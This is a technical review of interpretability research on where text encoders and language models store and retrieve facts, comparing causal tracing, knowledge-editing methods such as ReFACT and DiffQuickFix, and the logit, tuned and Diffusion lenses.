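Causal tracing localises knowledge more sharply in text encoders than in language models. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, traced the CLIP text encoder of Stable Diffusion and found that only one state could restore the correct image, the first layer's attention output at the last subject token. Arad, Orgad and Belinkov (2023), in *ReFACT*, changed individual facts by editing one MLP in the same encoder. Both results are hard to reconcile with the idea that an encoder retrieves a concept over many layers.

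### Tracing with pictures

Basu and his co-authors worked mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose CLIP encoder has 12 layers. They tested each layer's attention and MLP separately, which made 24 parts, numbered from self-attn-0 and mlp-0 to self-attn-11 and mlp-11.

The procedure follows the one for language models. For "A photo of a dog in a forest", the researchers add noise to the starting vector of "dog", restore the clean output of one part at one token, and run the later layers. Unlike a language model, a text encoder doesn't give a probability for the right answer, so testing the effect requires generating an image from the encoder's output and judging that image.

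The judge was CLIP-Score, which measures how similar CLIP's vector for a picture is to its vector for a caption. If $c$ is the caption, $x_*$ the picture from the corrupted run, and $x_{*,a}$ the picture after restoring part $a$, then

$$\text{indirect effect of } a = \left|\,\text{CLIPScore}(x_{*,a}, c) - \text{CLIPScore}(x_*, c)\,\right|.$$

The corrupted picture is the same whichever part they restore, so the researchers compared parts by the first score alone. They asked people which restorations produced a faithful picture, using ten prompts for each attribute. They then took the lowest average score among the parts that people accepted as the threshold for a larger set of captions.

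| Attribute | Form of the caption | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | "A photo of [object] in [location]" | 168 |
| Style | "A [object] in the style of [artist]" | 560 |
| Colour | "A [colour] [object]" | 560 |
| Action | "An [animal] [action]" | 56 |

Only self-attn-0 at the last subject token passed, and it passed for all four attributes. In the published examples, restoring self-attn-4 or self-attn-5 mostly gave pictures that didn't match the caption. Basu and colleagues contrast this with language models, where tracing points to MLPs in the middle layers.

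The claim that there is "only one" such state depends on the threshold, and CLIP-Score has a narrow range. When the researchers edited the model to remove the styles of 50 artists, the average score between the pictures and the artists' names fell only from 0.29 to 0.21, even though the styles were mostly gone. A part that restored some animal, but not a dog, could easily fall below the cut-off. If retrieval is gradual, we would expect partial contributions like this, and the test would probably miss them.

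### Editing the first attention layer

The researchers then edited the place that tracing had identified. Each attention part ends with a matrix, $W_{out}$, that transforms what attention has gathered before adding it to the hidden state. Their method, DiffQuickFix, looks for a new matrix that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert W_{out}k_i - v_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W_{out} - W'_{out} \rVert^2.$$

If the goal is to remove Van Gogh's style, $k_i$ is the vector that attention has gathered at the last token of "Van Gogh", and $v_i$ is the output of the original matrix $W'_{out}$ for "painting". The second term keeps the new matrix close to the original. The problem has an exact solution that takes less than a second to compute.

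One edit to the text encoder changed the President of the United States from Donald Trump to Joe Biden. The pictures' similarity to a caption naming Trump as president fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and their similarity to one naming Biden rose from 0.22 to 0.29. The same kind of edit in layers 1 to 11 hardly changed the pictures.

This agreement between tracing and editing is the strongest evidence for localised knowledge in a text encoder. Hase and colleagues found no such agreement in GPT-J. But DiffQuickFix changes only attention, so its failure in later layers doesn't show that the MLPs there store no knowledge.

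The edits also had limits. After the researchers replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, prompts about the scenery of Paris still produced the Eiffel Tower. After they removed Van Gogh's style, it could still appear for "Starry night painting", which shares no tokens with his name. The edits had evidently changed what the names produced without erasing the visual knowledge itself. This suggests that the first attention layer helps the name access that knowledge, which is stored in later layers or in the image model.

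### A wider spread in the image model

The same researchers also traced the image model by restoring one of its layers at every denoising step. They found causal states in many places, which differed by attribute. The first self-attention layer mattered for style but not objects, colour or action. A cross-attention layer in the middle of the network mattered for action, and a convolutional block near the start mattered for objects. Restoring that block brought back the object even when noise had replaced the whole text table in every later cross-attention layer.

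Part of this spread probably comes from the method. An image model's clean states contain a record of the clean picture as it forms. Copying them into the corrupted run at every step could restore the object from any layer that carries enough of the picture, whether or not that layer stores knowledge about the object. The text encoder doesn't have this problem because it doesn't process the picture.

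Knowledge may be less spread out across layers in newer image models. *FAIRFLOW* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, which use transformers. It replaced one layer's output with that layer's output for a different prompt, and measured how close the picture came to the one for the second prompt. The effect was concentrated in a small set of layers. However, it studied stereotypes of gender and race, and its results may not carry over to knowledge of animals or objects.

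### Which systems have the single state

This conflicts directly with the Diffusion Lens, because Stable Diffusion 2.1 also has the single state, and its larger CLIP encoder is one of the two that Toker and colleagues studied. Basu and colleagues again found that restoring self-attn-0 recovered the picture, while restoring self-attn-3 or self-attn-9 did not. They count 46 attention and MLP parts in this encoder, which fits the 23 layers that the image model uses, at two per layer.

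In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated the tracing on SD-XL and DeepFloyd but found no single causal state in their text encoders. They conclude that such a state arises only when a system uses a CLIP text encoder by itself.

SD-XL is a puzzling exception, since it uses two CLIP encoders side by side. If the noise affects both encoders and the researchers restore a state in only one, the image model still receives corrupted vectors from the other. In that case, SD-XL's failure may have little to do with how either encoder retrieves knowledge. Restoring self-attn-0 in both encoders at once would be an easy way to test this.

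Since tracing had failed in the newer systems, the 2024 paper introduced LocoGen, a method that instead tests the image model's cross-attention layers, where the text enters. LocoGen gives a few adjacent layers the vectors for a different prompt, while the other layers keep the original. For example, two layers might receive "a painting" while the rest receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh". If Van Gogh's style disappears from the image, those two layers control it.

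In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two adjacent layers out of 16 were enough to control a fact such as who the British monarch is. A few layers were also enough in Stable Diffusion 2.1, in OpenJourney (a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion) and in SD-XL, which has 70 cross-attention layers. In DeepFloyd, the controlling layers varied with the prompt, beginning at layer 6 for the British monarch and layer 12 for the US president.

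When people checked every system except DeepFloyd, they saw at least some change in 92.58% of comparisons. They gave one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale in 86.67% of cases for facts, but in only 37.5% for style.

LocoGen shows where the image model uses a fact. The image model's cross-attention layers all receive the text encoder's final output, so the method can't show which encoder layer the fact appeared in.

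### Rewriting a fact in one MLP

ReFACT adapts ROME, the rank-one editing method from language models, to the CLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. To make "The Prince of Wales" produce Prince William instead of Prince Charles, it changes the second matrix of one MLP. The edited matrix maps the key for the last subject token, "Wales", to a new value $v^*$. The edit alters 0.24% of the system's parameters.

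ROME's way of choosing the new value worked poorly in this setting, so Arad and colleagues replaced it. Let $E(x)$ be the encoder's final vector for the end-of-caption marker of a text $x$, and $E_v(s)$ the same vector for the prompt $s$ when the chosen MLP outputs $v$ at the last subject token. They search for

$$v^* = \arg\min_v \frac{\exp\left(d(E_v(s), E(x_1))\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\left(d(E_v(s), E(x_j))\right)},$$

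where $d$ is distance, $x_1$ is "Prince William", and the other texts are "Prince Charles" and unrelated captions. This pulls the final vector for "The Prince of Wales" towards William and away from the rest. The search therefore aims directly at the encoder's output and accepts any value that gets there.

RoAD, a dataset collected to test the method, contains 100 edits to people's roles and to the appearance of things, ten of which were reserved for choosing settings. A CLIP model classified each picture as closer to the new answer or the old one.

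| On RoAD | Edited prompt | Related prompts | Similar subjects left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 1.15% | 3.76% | 99.36% |
| ReFACT | 93.38% | 86.80% | 95.44% |
| Unedited model with the new answer in the prompt | 98.13% | 96.68% | 99.36% |

ReFACT's edits took effect in 93.38% of pictures generated from the edited prompts (efficacy) and 86.80% of those generated from related prompts, such as "The Prince of Wales in the park" (generalisation). The edits therefore extend beyond the exact phrase edited. ReFACT is less good at changing a single feature of a person. For example, adding glasses to a celebrity could change the whole face, and moving the edit to another layer helped only slightly or not at all.

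These edits don't show that the fact was stored in the MLP that the researchers changed. Edits worked at every layer tested, as a selection from the validation results shows. Counting from 0, the best layer was 7 on RoAD and 9 on the TIME dataset, which covers default appearances such as the colour of roses. The overall score combines generalisation with how well an edit leaves other subjects alone, with 1 being a perfect score.

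| Layer edited | RoAD: edited prompt | RoAD: overall score | TIME: edited prompt | TIME: overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.896 | 92.5% | 0.777 |
| 3 | 100% | 0.906 | 95.5% | 0.789 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.878 | 93.0% | 0.795 |
| 7 | 100% | 0.955 | 94.0% | 0.790 |
| 9 | 100% | 0.935 | 94.5% | 0.817 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 0.934 | 99.0% | 0.816 |

The RoAD scores come from only ten edits, so layer 7's lead over layer 9 could easily be due to chance. ROME's edits in GPT-J also worked at almost every layer.

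Facial expressions were more sensitive to the choice of layer. Arad and her co-authors edited prompts for a male or female doctor to produce six emotions, such as anger and surprise, with 50 pictures for each. Edits in the lower layers changed the expressions most. They take this as a sign that lower layers encode more information about emotions, though it may only mean that an edit needs several later layers to develop into a visible expression.

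*Diffusion Lens*, which ReFACT's three authors also worked on, groups ReFACT with the localised view. ReFACT itself suggests that different layers encode different features, and cites *Diffusion Lens* in support. This is a milder claim than that each fact has one location.

### An early state that later layers elaborate

The tracing and Diffusion Lens results can both hold for CLIP because the two methods treat the later layers differently. In tracing, every later layer processes the repaired subject after self-attn-0 is restored, whereas the Diffusion Lens skips the later layers when it generates an image from an early one. Tracing can therefore find an early state that is enough for the later layers to produce the right output, even if they still have most of the processing to do. This explanation is an inference from the two procedures, and none of these papers tests it.

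What self-attn-0 computes makes the explanation plausible. For one attention head, its output at token $i$ is

$$a_i = W\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\,\text{norm}(h^0_j),$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ are the attention weights, $h^0_j$ the starting vectors, and $W$ a fixed matrix from training. If the subject is the single token "dog", restoring this output puts back a transformed copy of the clean starting vector for "dog". No MLP has run yet. The restored state may supply little more than the subject's identity, which later layers then turn into a detailed animal. The Eiffel Tower edit fits this account, because it redirected the name without removing knowledge of the tower.

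However, the matrix $W$ could already add some visual features, so the formula doesn't prove that retrieval comes later. A control from the original language-model experiments would test this by restoring self-attn-0 while holding the outputs of later MLPs at their corrupted values. If the picture still recovers, self-attn-0 supplies almost everything the image model needs, which would be strong evidence against gradual retrieval. If it recovers only when the later MLPs can respond, those layers must contribute. Applying the Diffusion Lens to each layer of the restored run would then show whether the animal still takes shape gradually.

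The choice of subjects also reduces the conflict. The tracing captions named everyday objects such as dogs, pizzas and laptops, and the artists were famous. The Diffusion Lens found that familiar concepts emerge earlier. Tracing the 27 unfamiliar animals would be a much harder test of the claim that one early state is enough.

### Why restoring a later state fails

Even if later layers contribute, restoring one of them may not help. One possible reason is that the repair reaches only one token. By the time self-attn-4 runs, the tokens after "dog" have attended to a corrupted "dog" in four layers. These tokens include the end-of-caption marker and the padding, whose rows the image model also receives. The marker is especially important because, as Arad and colleagues point out, it can gather information from the whole prompt.

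The Diffusion Lens avoids this problem by passing on every row from a clean run. Restoring the whole table after any layer would reproduce the clean picture exactly, because the later layers have no other input. The layer at which restoring one token stops working therefore depends partly on how far information about the subject has spread. This is also an inference, and two details show that it can't be the whole explanation.

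Restoring mlp-0 fails even though it comes immediately after self-attn-0. The other tokens are equally corrupted in both cases, because tokens exchange information only through attention and both restorations happen between the exchanges in layers 0 and 1. The results probably differ because each restoration appears to replace only what one part adds to the running sum. Restoring mlp-0 leaves the corrupted output of self-attn-0 in place, even at the subject's own token.

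ReFACT also shows that a late change at the subject's token can reach other tokens. After an edit in layer 10, only layer 11 remains to pass the change to the end-of-caption marker, yet the edit worked in almost every validation image. But the search selected the inserted value for its effect on the marker, whereas a late layer's clean output is only its usual contribution and may be too small to outweigh the corruption.

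A better tracing experiment would restore the whole running sum at the last subject token, one layer at a time, and then also restore it at the end-of-caption marker and the padding. If recovery faded slowly at later layers, and restoring the marker brought it back, the spread of information would explain much of the failure. If recovery still stopped right after self-attn-0, the case for a single location would be much stronger.

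Kaplan and colleagues' method of generating a picture from selected rows would give a more direct test. After a late restoration, the image model would receive only the final vector of the last subject token, with padding vectors replacing the other rows. If the corrupted rows were the only obstacle, the picture should show the right subject. The test would work only for subjects that this row can produce in a clean run.

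### The same contrast between CLIP and T5

Both methods suggest that knowledge is more localised in CLIP than in T5. Tracing finds a single state in the CLIP encoders of Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 but none in DeepFloyd's T5. With the Diffusion Lens, CLIP's first meaningful picture already resembles the final animal, while T5's pictures come to resemble it in stages.

This agreement is weaker evidence for gradual retrieval in T5 than it seems, because T5's bidirectional attention alone could explain the tracing result. T5 has no causal mask, so noise in the subject's starting vector can reach every token in the first layer, including those before the subject. Restoring one token would then leave more of the table corrupted than it does in CLIP, even if T5 retrieved the subject in a single step.

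An editing experiment on DeepFloyd suggests the same thing. In the follow-up study, Basu and colleagues edited its cross-attention layers to treat the last subject token differently, and got meaningless pictures. They think this happened because, in T5, tokens after the subject also carry essential information about it. A fair trace of T5 would have to restore every token that carries information about the subject, and nobody yet knows which tokens do.

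## The evidence that language models recall facts over many layers

Causal tracing and entity cells suggest that language models recall facts at particular layers. Other studies track hidden states across layers and find that an answer forms gradually over much of the network. Many of these studies use the logit lens or the tuned lens, which work much like the Diffusion Lens but produce words instead of pictures.

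### Reading a layer as words

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, introduced the logit lens. A language model normally turns its last hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, by applying the final layer norm and multiplying by a fixed matrix $W_U$. The logit lens applies the same step to an earlier layer:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h^l) = ln_f(h^l)\,W_U.$$

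Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, spell out what this leaves out. Each layer adds an update to the running sum, so the model's real output, written in terms of $h^l$, is

$$\text{output} = ln_f\Big(h^l + \sum_{k=l}^{L-1} F_k(h^k)\Big)W_U,$$

where $F_k(h^k)$ is the update that turns $h^k$ into $h^{k+1}$. The logit lens sets all the remaining updates to zero. The Diffusion Lens does the same, with the image model in place of $W_U$.

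In GPT-2, the guesses were usually nonsense at first, then words of the right grammatical type, and finally good guesses. Given the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess completed the last word as "autoreceptor", and later layers changed it to "autoregressive".

nostalgebraist also gave a reason to expect gradual change. Developers usually train these models with weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. If the size of an update is proportional to the weights behind it, one update of size 1 costs 1, while ten updates of size 0.1 cost only 0.1 in total. Training therefore favours many small changes over one large one. The argument should hold for any text encoder trained with weight decay, but it describes a general pressure and doesn't rule out looking up some facts in a single step.

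The logit lens works poorly on several other models. For one prompt in GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top guess in more than half the layers was often just the input token. Belrose and colleagues attribute such failures partly to drift, meaning that layers far apart in the network represent the same features differently. Their tuned lens corrects for this with a small translator for each layer:

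$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h^l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h^l + b_l).$$

The matrix $A_l$ converts the hidden state into the last layer's coordinates, and the vector $b_l$ stands in for what the missing layers add on average. Training adjusts both until the prediction is as close as possible to the model's final prediction.

In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's average token probabilities were 4 to 5 bits away from the model's final ones, and the tuned lens's translators greatly reduced this bias. By comparison, the smallest and largest Pythia models in the study differ by only 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens also seems to rely on features that the model uses. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the features whose removal most changed the lens's output also tended to change the model's output most, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

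| | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Diffusion Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | One token's hidden state | One token's hidden state | Every token's hidden state, including padding |
| Reader | The model's own output step | A translator, then the model's own output step | The image model |
| New training | None | One translator per layer | None |
| Result | Probabilities for the next token | Probabilities for the next token | Pictures that someone has to judge |

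Toker and colleagues avoided trained readers partly because they might add information of their own. Belrose and colleagues argue that the tuned lens's translators are not rewarded for learning anything beyond what the model has learned, because they are trained on the model's own predictions and not on correct answers. But those predictions also depend on what the later layers have learned. If the state at layer 5 identifies the Eiffel Tower, and later layers usually turn this into "Paris", a translator for layer 5 could learn to make the same connection. The tuned lens may therefore place recall at too early a layer, while an untrained lens may place it at too late a layer.

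The choice of lens can reverse a result. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) read the same early layers of Pythia-6.9B with the tuned lens and the logit lens. With the tuned lens, the top prediction at the first layer was one of the ten most frequent tokens over 75% of the time, whereas rare tokens dominated with the logit lens. The researchers trust the tuned lens here, and checked it by training a version of it in which the token "the" had a thousandth of its usual influence. "The" was still the second most common prediction in the early layers.

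A third method, Patchscopes, inserts a hidden state into a second prompt and lets a language model continue the text. Like the Diffusion Lens, it uses a whole generative model to interpret the hidden state. Kaplan and colleagues used this approach in their experiment with split words in Llama 2. Goswami and Bompilwar point out that when the continuation makes no sense, it is hard to tell whether the hidden state, the model interpreting it or the second prompt caused the problem.

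### The layer at which an answer appears

Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to find the earliest layer at which a model's final answer becomes its top guess. They tested each model on factual questions from the MQuAKE dataset with answers of one to three tokens, such as "New York City" for the location of the Statue of Liberty, and kept only the questions it answered correctly. For comparison, they also tracked ordinary words in Wikipedia text. Both models below have 32 layers.

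| Token the model produces | Pythia-6.9B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | About layer 5 | About layer 5 |
| One-token answer to a factual question | About layer 15 | About layer 20 |
| First token of a longer answer | About layer 25 | About layer 25 |

Later tokens in a long answer emerged at earlier layers. For three-token answers in Pythia, the first token emerged at about layer 27, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12. After producing a first token such as "New", the model has much less of the answer left to determine.

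This resembles the result for animals, where a kangaroo can emerge at layer 8 of 24 and most rare species emerge near the top. But "the" probably emerges early for a different reason. Early layers have little context, so they predict frequent tokens. When Pythia's first layer predicts one of the ten most frequent tokens, the prediction changes by the last layer about 80% of the time. An early "the" may therefore be a default that happens to be right. A kangaroo is not an obvious default for an image model, so its early appearance is better evidence that the encoder has processed the name. Correct defaults don't explain the whole pattern in language models, however, because the order was much the same when the researchers recorded the last time a token rose past each rank instead of the first.

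The factual questions resemble the animal prompts more closely, but they vary the length of the answer rather than how well known the subject is. A rare animal's name is split into several tokens in the prompt, which the encoder has to combine, whereas a long answer is split into tokens in the output. One-token answers are also likely to be more common words. The gap between short and long answers disappeared when the models recalled a wrong fact. Gupta and colleagues suggest that wrong facts are easier to recall, which is possible but untested.

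Belrose and colleagues come closer to testing rarity. They counted the layers that Pythia 12B needed before its top answer to a question stopped changing. They also used 143 copies of the model saved during training to find when it had settled on that answer. In all eleven tasks they report, questions that the model learned late also tended to need more layers. The rank correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.66, and were between 0.53 and 0.58 on three sets of science questions.

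A model probably learns about gerenuks later in training than about chickens, because it sees fewer examples. This gives an independent reason to expect rare animals to emerge in later layers. The parallel is loose, though, because the tasks were multiple-choice and several tested reasoning more than recall. The results again depended on the lens. On a task about recognising duplicate questions, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens.

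Neither result shows a language model moving from general to specific. The closest evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, where Gupta and colleagues found that all the permitted answers rose to the top of the model's ranked predictions in roughly the first half of the layers, and the model chose between them in the second half.

They confirmed this without a lens, by copying a hidden state from a question about sentiment into an exam question with the options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they copied the state at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it at a late layer. The model therefore finds the right kind of answer before the specific one, much as a picture can show the wrong mammal at one layer and a dik-dik at a later one. But the prompt contained four worked examples of the permitted answers, so finding the right kind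 of answer needn't involve any recall from the weights.

### Facts that are present before the model can express them

A language model may retrieve a fact in earlier layers than the ones where the answer becomes a likely output. Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, studied how Llama models represent facts about the first 50 chemical elements. After the prompt "The atomic number of Mg is", the logit lens showed the answer "12" entering Llama-3-8B's 50 most probable tokens only in the later layers. Yet linear probes could predict numerical properties such as atomic number and atomic mass well from the middle layers. The middle layers evidently held the information in a form that a trained probe could decode but the model's output step could not.

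The probes could have memorised which number goes with which element, which is the weakness that worried Toker and colleagues. Each property had data for only 50 elements, with 11 wordings for each. Memorisation would have been possible if the same element appeared in both the training and test data under different wordings.

An intervention by Lei and Cooper gives stronger evidence. They predicted one element's hidden state from its place in the periodic table and the hidden states of the other elements, inserted the prediction at layer 20 of the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B, and asked for the atomic number. The answer was within 2 of the correct number for 72% of elements when they arranged the elements in a spiral, which reflects the table's repeating groups, compared with 10% when they used a line with the atomic numbers shuffled. Layer 20, a quarter of the way up, therefore seems to hold numerical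 information that the model can use. Some of this information probably concerns numbers in general, because the figure was still 48% with prompts that never mentioned elements.

*interpreting GPT* gives a simpler example. The prompt used the word "plasma" and then repeated the phrase that had led up to it. GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" again, but the word became its top guess only in the last few layers. The model must have kept some record of the word all along, since it had to copy it from the prompt. If an image model similarly misses information that is already present, the Diffusion Lens will give an emergence layer later than the layer of retrieval.

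Other evidence suggests that retrieval itself builds up with depth. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using the hidden states that either that model or a different one produced for the question. On questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, the model's own hidden states gave better predictions for facts but not for mathematics.

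This advantage was close to zero in the early layers, became reliable at about layers 10 to 15, and grew from there. Ashuach and colleagues consider this consistent with memory retrieval that accumulates as the model processes the question. The advantage was small, at around 5%. They also tested no interventions, so the signal may accompany retrieval without contributing to it.

The curve also averages over thousands of questions. If a model retrieved every fact in one step, but at layer 10 for some facts, layer 15 for others and layer 20 for the rest, the average would still rise gradually. The Diffusion Lens percentages and the attributes rate from Geva and colleagues both have the same problem. To show that retrieval is gradual, researchers would need to follow individual facts across the layers.

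### How many layers one fact needs

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, did this for 2,000 facts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). One prompt was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the models complete with "German". The researchers used two interventions on the tokens of her name.

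*Lock* finds where the model can stop processing the name. The researchers copied the name's hidden states from one layer into every layer above it, so the name received no further processing while the rest of the prompt continued as usual. They looked for the earliest layer they could copy from with the model still answering "German".

*Isolate* finds which of the layers up to that point are needed. The researchers ran a second prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. They then passed Merkel's hidden states through a chosen set of layers and gave the skipped layers the states for Gates. If the model still output "German", the skipped layers were not needed. The search started from the bottom and made each jump as long as possible. In the published example, jumping to layer 5 changed the output to "English", but jumping to layer 4 and then to layer 8 preserved "German".

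A second search, which could continue beyond the layer found by locking, looked for alternative paths.

| Average over facts | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer where the main path ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Length of the main path, including the starting vectors | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
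| Layer where the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |

The main paths are the better evidence for gradual retrieval. Most facts needed several layers in succession, and removing any one of them from the path lost the answer. This pattern appears in individual facts, so it can't be an artifact of averaging across facts. In Llama, two-thirds of the main paths skipped no layers, so "non-contiguous" describes Qwen better than Llama.

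Redundancy doesn't support gradual retrieval, because if either of two layers could look up a fact in one step, retrieval would be redundant without being gradual. Hochman and colleagues also say it is unclear whether models use the alternative paths in normal operation or whether the paths are leftovers from training. Redundancy does help explain Hase and colleagues' finding that edits work at so many layers. Hochman and colleagues offer a related explanation, that an edit can succeed by changing any necessary stage of the computation, wherever the knowledge is stored.

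Even on a main path, a layer can be necessary without contributing knowledge. It might prepare the name for retrieval or convert a retrieved fact into a usable form. Some of the steps could only be assembling the name, since nearly all the subjects had names of several tokens. Busigin and Pinter estimate that assembly could run to about layer 10 in Llama, well past the end of its average path. Hochman and colleagues used Patchscopes to look for the point where a hidden state carried the subject's full name, but they found one on only 12.9% of Llama's main paths and 9.1% of Qwen's, so the role of assembly remains unclear.

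The experiment also scored each answer as right or wrong, so it couldn't detect when a model had reached "a European language" but not yet "German". Paths for a place's continent were sometimes shorter than paths for a company's headquarters, which is weak evidence that general facts need fewer layers. But the order of the relations by path length differed between the two models, and between main and alternative paths.

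Processing of the name can stop at about layer 5 in Llama 3.1 8B, yet Gupta and colleagues first saw one-token answers at about layer 20 in the very similar Llama-3-8B. The two experiments used different facts, but that probably doesn't explain such a wide gap. Perhaps the name's hidden state already contains "German" by layer 5, and the model extracts it much later. Or perhaps this state mostly just identifies Merkel, and later layers look up her language at the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues found attention heads whose own weights link subjects to answers, which makes the second explanation plausible for at least some facts. Either explanation could also apply to the early attention state in CLIP.

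### Where text encoders differ

A language model has to end by predicting one token, and it seems to discard facts that don't help with this. Lei and Cooper found that prompts about an element's atomic number also activated information about its group (its column in the periodic table). That information was as readable in the middle layers as when the prompt asked for the group, but it faded in the later layers. Facts also faded in the later layers for prompts phrased as questions, where the next token is often "The".

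A text encoder has no reason to narrow its output to a single word, so it may have no counterpart to some of the layers that language models use for choosing one. A 24-layer encoder therefore won't necessarily reach the same stage at layer 15 as a 32-layer language model does at layer 20, even though both layers are the same fraction of the way through the network.

Words are also a poor way to show a half-formed concept, because no single token means "a small hoofed animal whose face is not yet settled". A picture can show thin legs and brown fur alongside the wrong face, so an annotator can see which parts are right. But the logit lens and tuned lens rank the whole vocabulary, so a researcher can see the right answer rise from 500th place to fifth. A picture usually shows only one animal, and four pictures per layer give only a rough idea of the alternatives.

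The direction of attention also limits the comparison. In a model whose attention runs only from left to right, locking the name's hidden states stops all further processing of the subject at its source. The same intervention would make sense in CLIP, which has the same kind of attention. In T5, attention runs in both directions, so the concept could still develop in the other tokens' hidden states after the animal's tokens were locked. Of the encoders, T5 resembles these language models least, but it shows the clearest sequence from general to specific.

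## Whether a layer's image shows what the layer has retrieved

Toker and colleagues describe each picture as showing a layer's state "as interpreted by the diffusion model", which learned to interpret only the encoder's final output. If layer 16 yields a correct dik-dik, its vectors almost certainly single out that animal in a form the diffusion model can use, since the model is very unlikely to draw a dik-dik by accident. A wrong picture from layer 12 is much weaker evidence that the layer hasn't retrieved the animal, because its vectors may already single it out in a form the diffusion model can't use.

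Even a correct picture of a dik-dik doesn't show that the encoder supplied the animal's appearance. The image model learned what dik-diks look like from captioned photographs, so it may only need vectors that identify the name. Similarly, newer image models can often work out the arrangement of several objects in a scene from vectors from which Spingarn and colleagues had removed the context.

A layer's image can be wrong even when the encoder already has the information needed for a correct one. *Decoding Vision Transformers* applied the Diffusion Lens to the 48-layer CLIP image encoder of Kandinsky 2.2, a system that can turn a photo into a vector and then into a new picture. When the input was a photo of a cup, the pictures began to resemble the cup only around layer 30, although the encoder had received the whole photo at the start. Before then, the information was probably in the vectors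 for separate patches of the photo, or in a form that the image model couldn't use.

### Training an image model for each layer

One way to meet this objection is to train a new image model on the layer in question. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) did this for several layers of Mistral-7B, a language model that writes text. Each image model used the Stable Diffusion 2 design and the same 46 million captioned pictures, and took about a week to train on 32 data-centre graphics cards. GPT-4o then scored how well the pictures matched 1,600 difficult prompts, from 0 to 1.

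| Mistral-7B layer used for training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting vectors | 0.375 |
| Layer 15 | 0.725 |
| Last layer but one | 0.710 |
| Last layer | 0.675 |

Layer 15, less than halfway up, gave the best pictures of the four. Applying the Diffusion Lens to the system trained on the last layer would probably make layer 15 look unfinished, even though a different image model can use layer 15 better than the last layer. *DiT-Air (2025)* similarly reports that layers 28 and 42 of a 56-layer language model gave a better balance of results than the last layer.

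This may not carry over to T5. The last layers of a language model specialise in predicting the next word, which T5's encoder doesn't do. When Wang and colleagues trained image models on an average of all the layers, Mistral's score rose from 0.675 to 0.769, but T5's rose only from 0.741 to 0.747. They suggest that T5's later layers build on what the earlier ones established. They did not train an image model on any single intermediate layer of T5, and their prompts tested skills such as counting and comparison more than knowledge of rare animals.

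Retraining has another problem, which Toker and colleagues raise in their reply to the readability objection. A trained reader could add information of its own. An image model with 870 million parameters could learn to draw a dik-dik directly from the starting vectors of its name, and a correct picture would then not show whether the encoder had retrieved anything.

A small translator between layers, like those of the tuned lens, would have less capacity to do this. It could still memorise which final vectors go with "dik-dik" if the name appeared in its training prompts, but researchers could prevent this by leaving all the test animals out of those prompts. If the translator then produced a dik-dik from layer 8, that layer must already have contained whatever distinguishes the animal. A failure would still be ambiguous, because the translator might not work for animals outside its training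 data.

Goswami and Bompilwar suggest checking Patchscopes by interpreting the same hidden state with several models, and this check would also work here. DeepFloyd IF, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 all use T5-XXL, so a researcher could give all three image models the same intermediate T5 states, leaving the CLIP inputs of the last two blank. If a dik-dik emerged at layer 12 with one image model and layer 20 with another, the difference would have to come from the image models.

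An even easier test would be to change the strength of classifier-free guidance. Wang and colleagues found that guidance strength can have a larger effect than the choice of text encoder on how well a picture matches its prompt. Stronger guidance might turn a vague antelope in layer 12's image into a recognisable dik-dik. If the emergence layer changes with guidance strength, it doesn't measure the encoder alone.

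### Smooth curves from sudden changes

Like the curves for language models, the percentages for groups of prompts are averages, so they can make abrupt changes look gradual. Suppose the pictures of ten animals each change abruptly from unrelated to perfect, one at every second layer from 5 to 23. The share of correct pictures would still rise in a straight line, from 20% at layer 8 to 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% at the other sampled layers, 12, 16, 20 and 24.

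The four seeds per prompt could help distinguish the two cases. If the changes were abrupt, either all four of an animal's pictures or none of them would be correct at any given layer. If every picture instead had a 60% chance of being correct at layer 16, about 84% of the animals would have both correct and incorrect pictures there. Toker and colleagues report the standard deviation across seeds for each group, which doesn't show how the results split within each animal, but their annotators' answers should.

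This objection doesn't apply to the gap between familiar and unfamiliar animals, which concerns when animals emerge, not how suddenly. It also doesn't apply to the sequences of pictures from T5, because each sequence follows a single animal. But the smooth curves for unfamiliar animals and celebrities don't, by themselves, support gradual retrieval.

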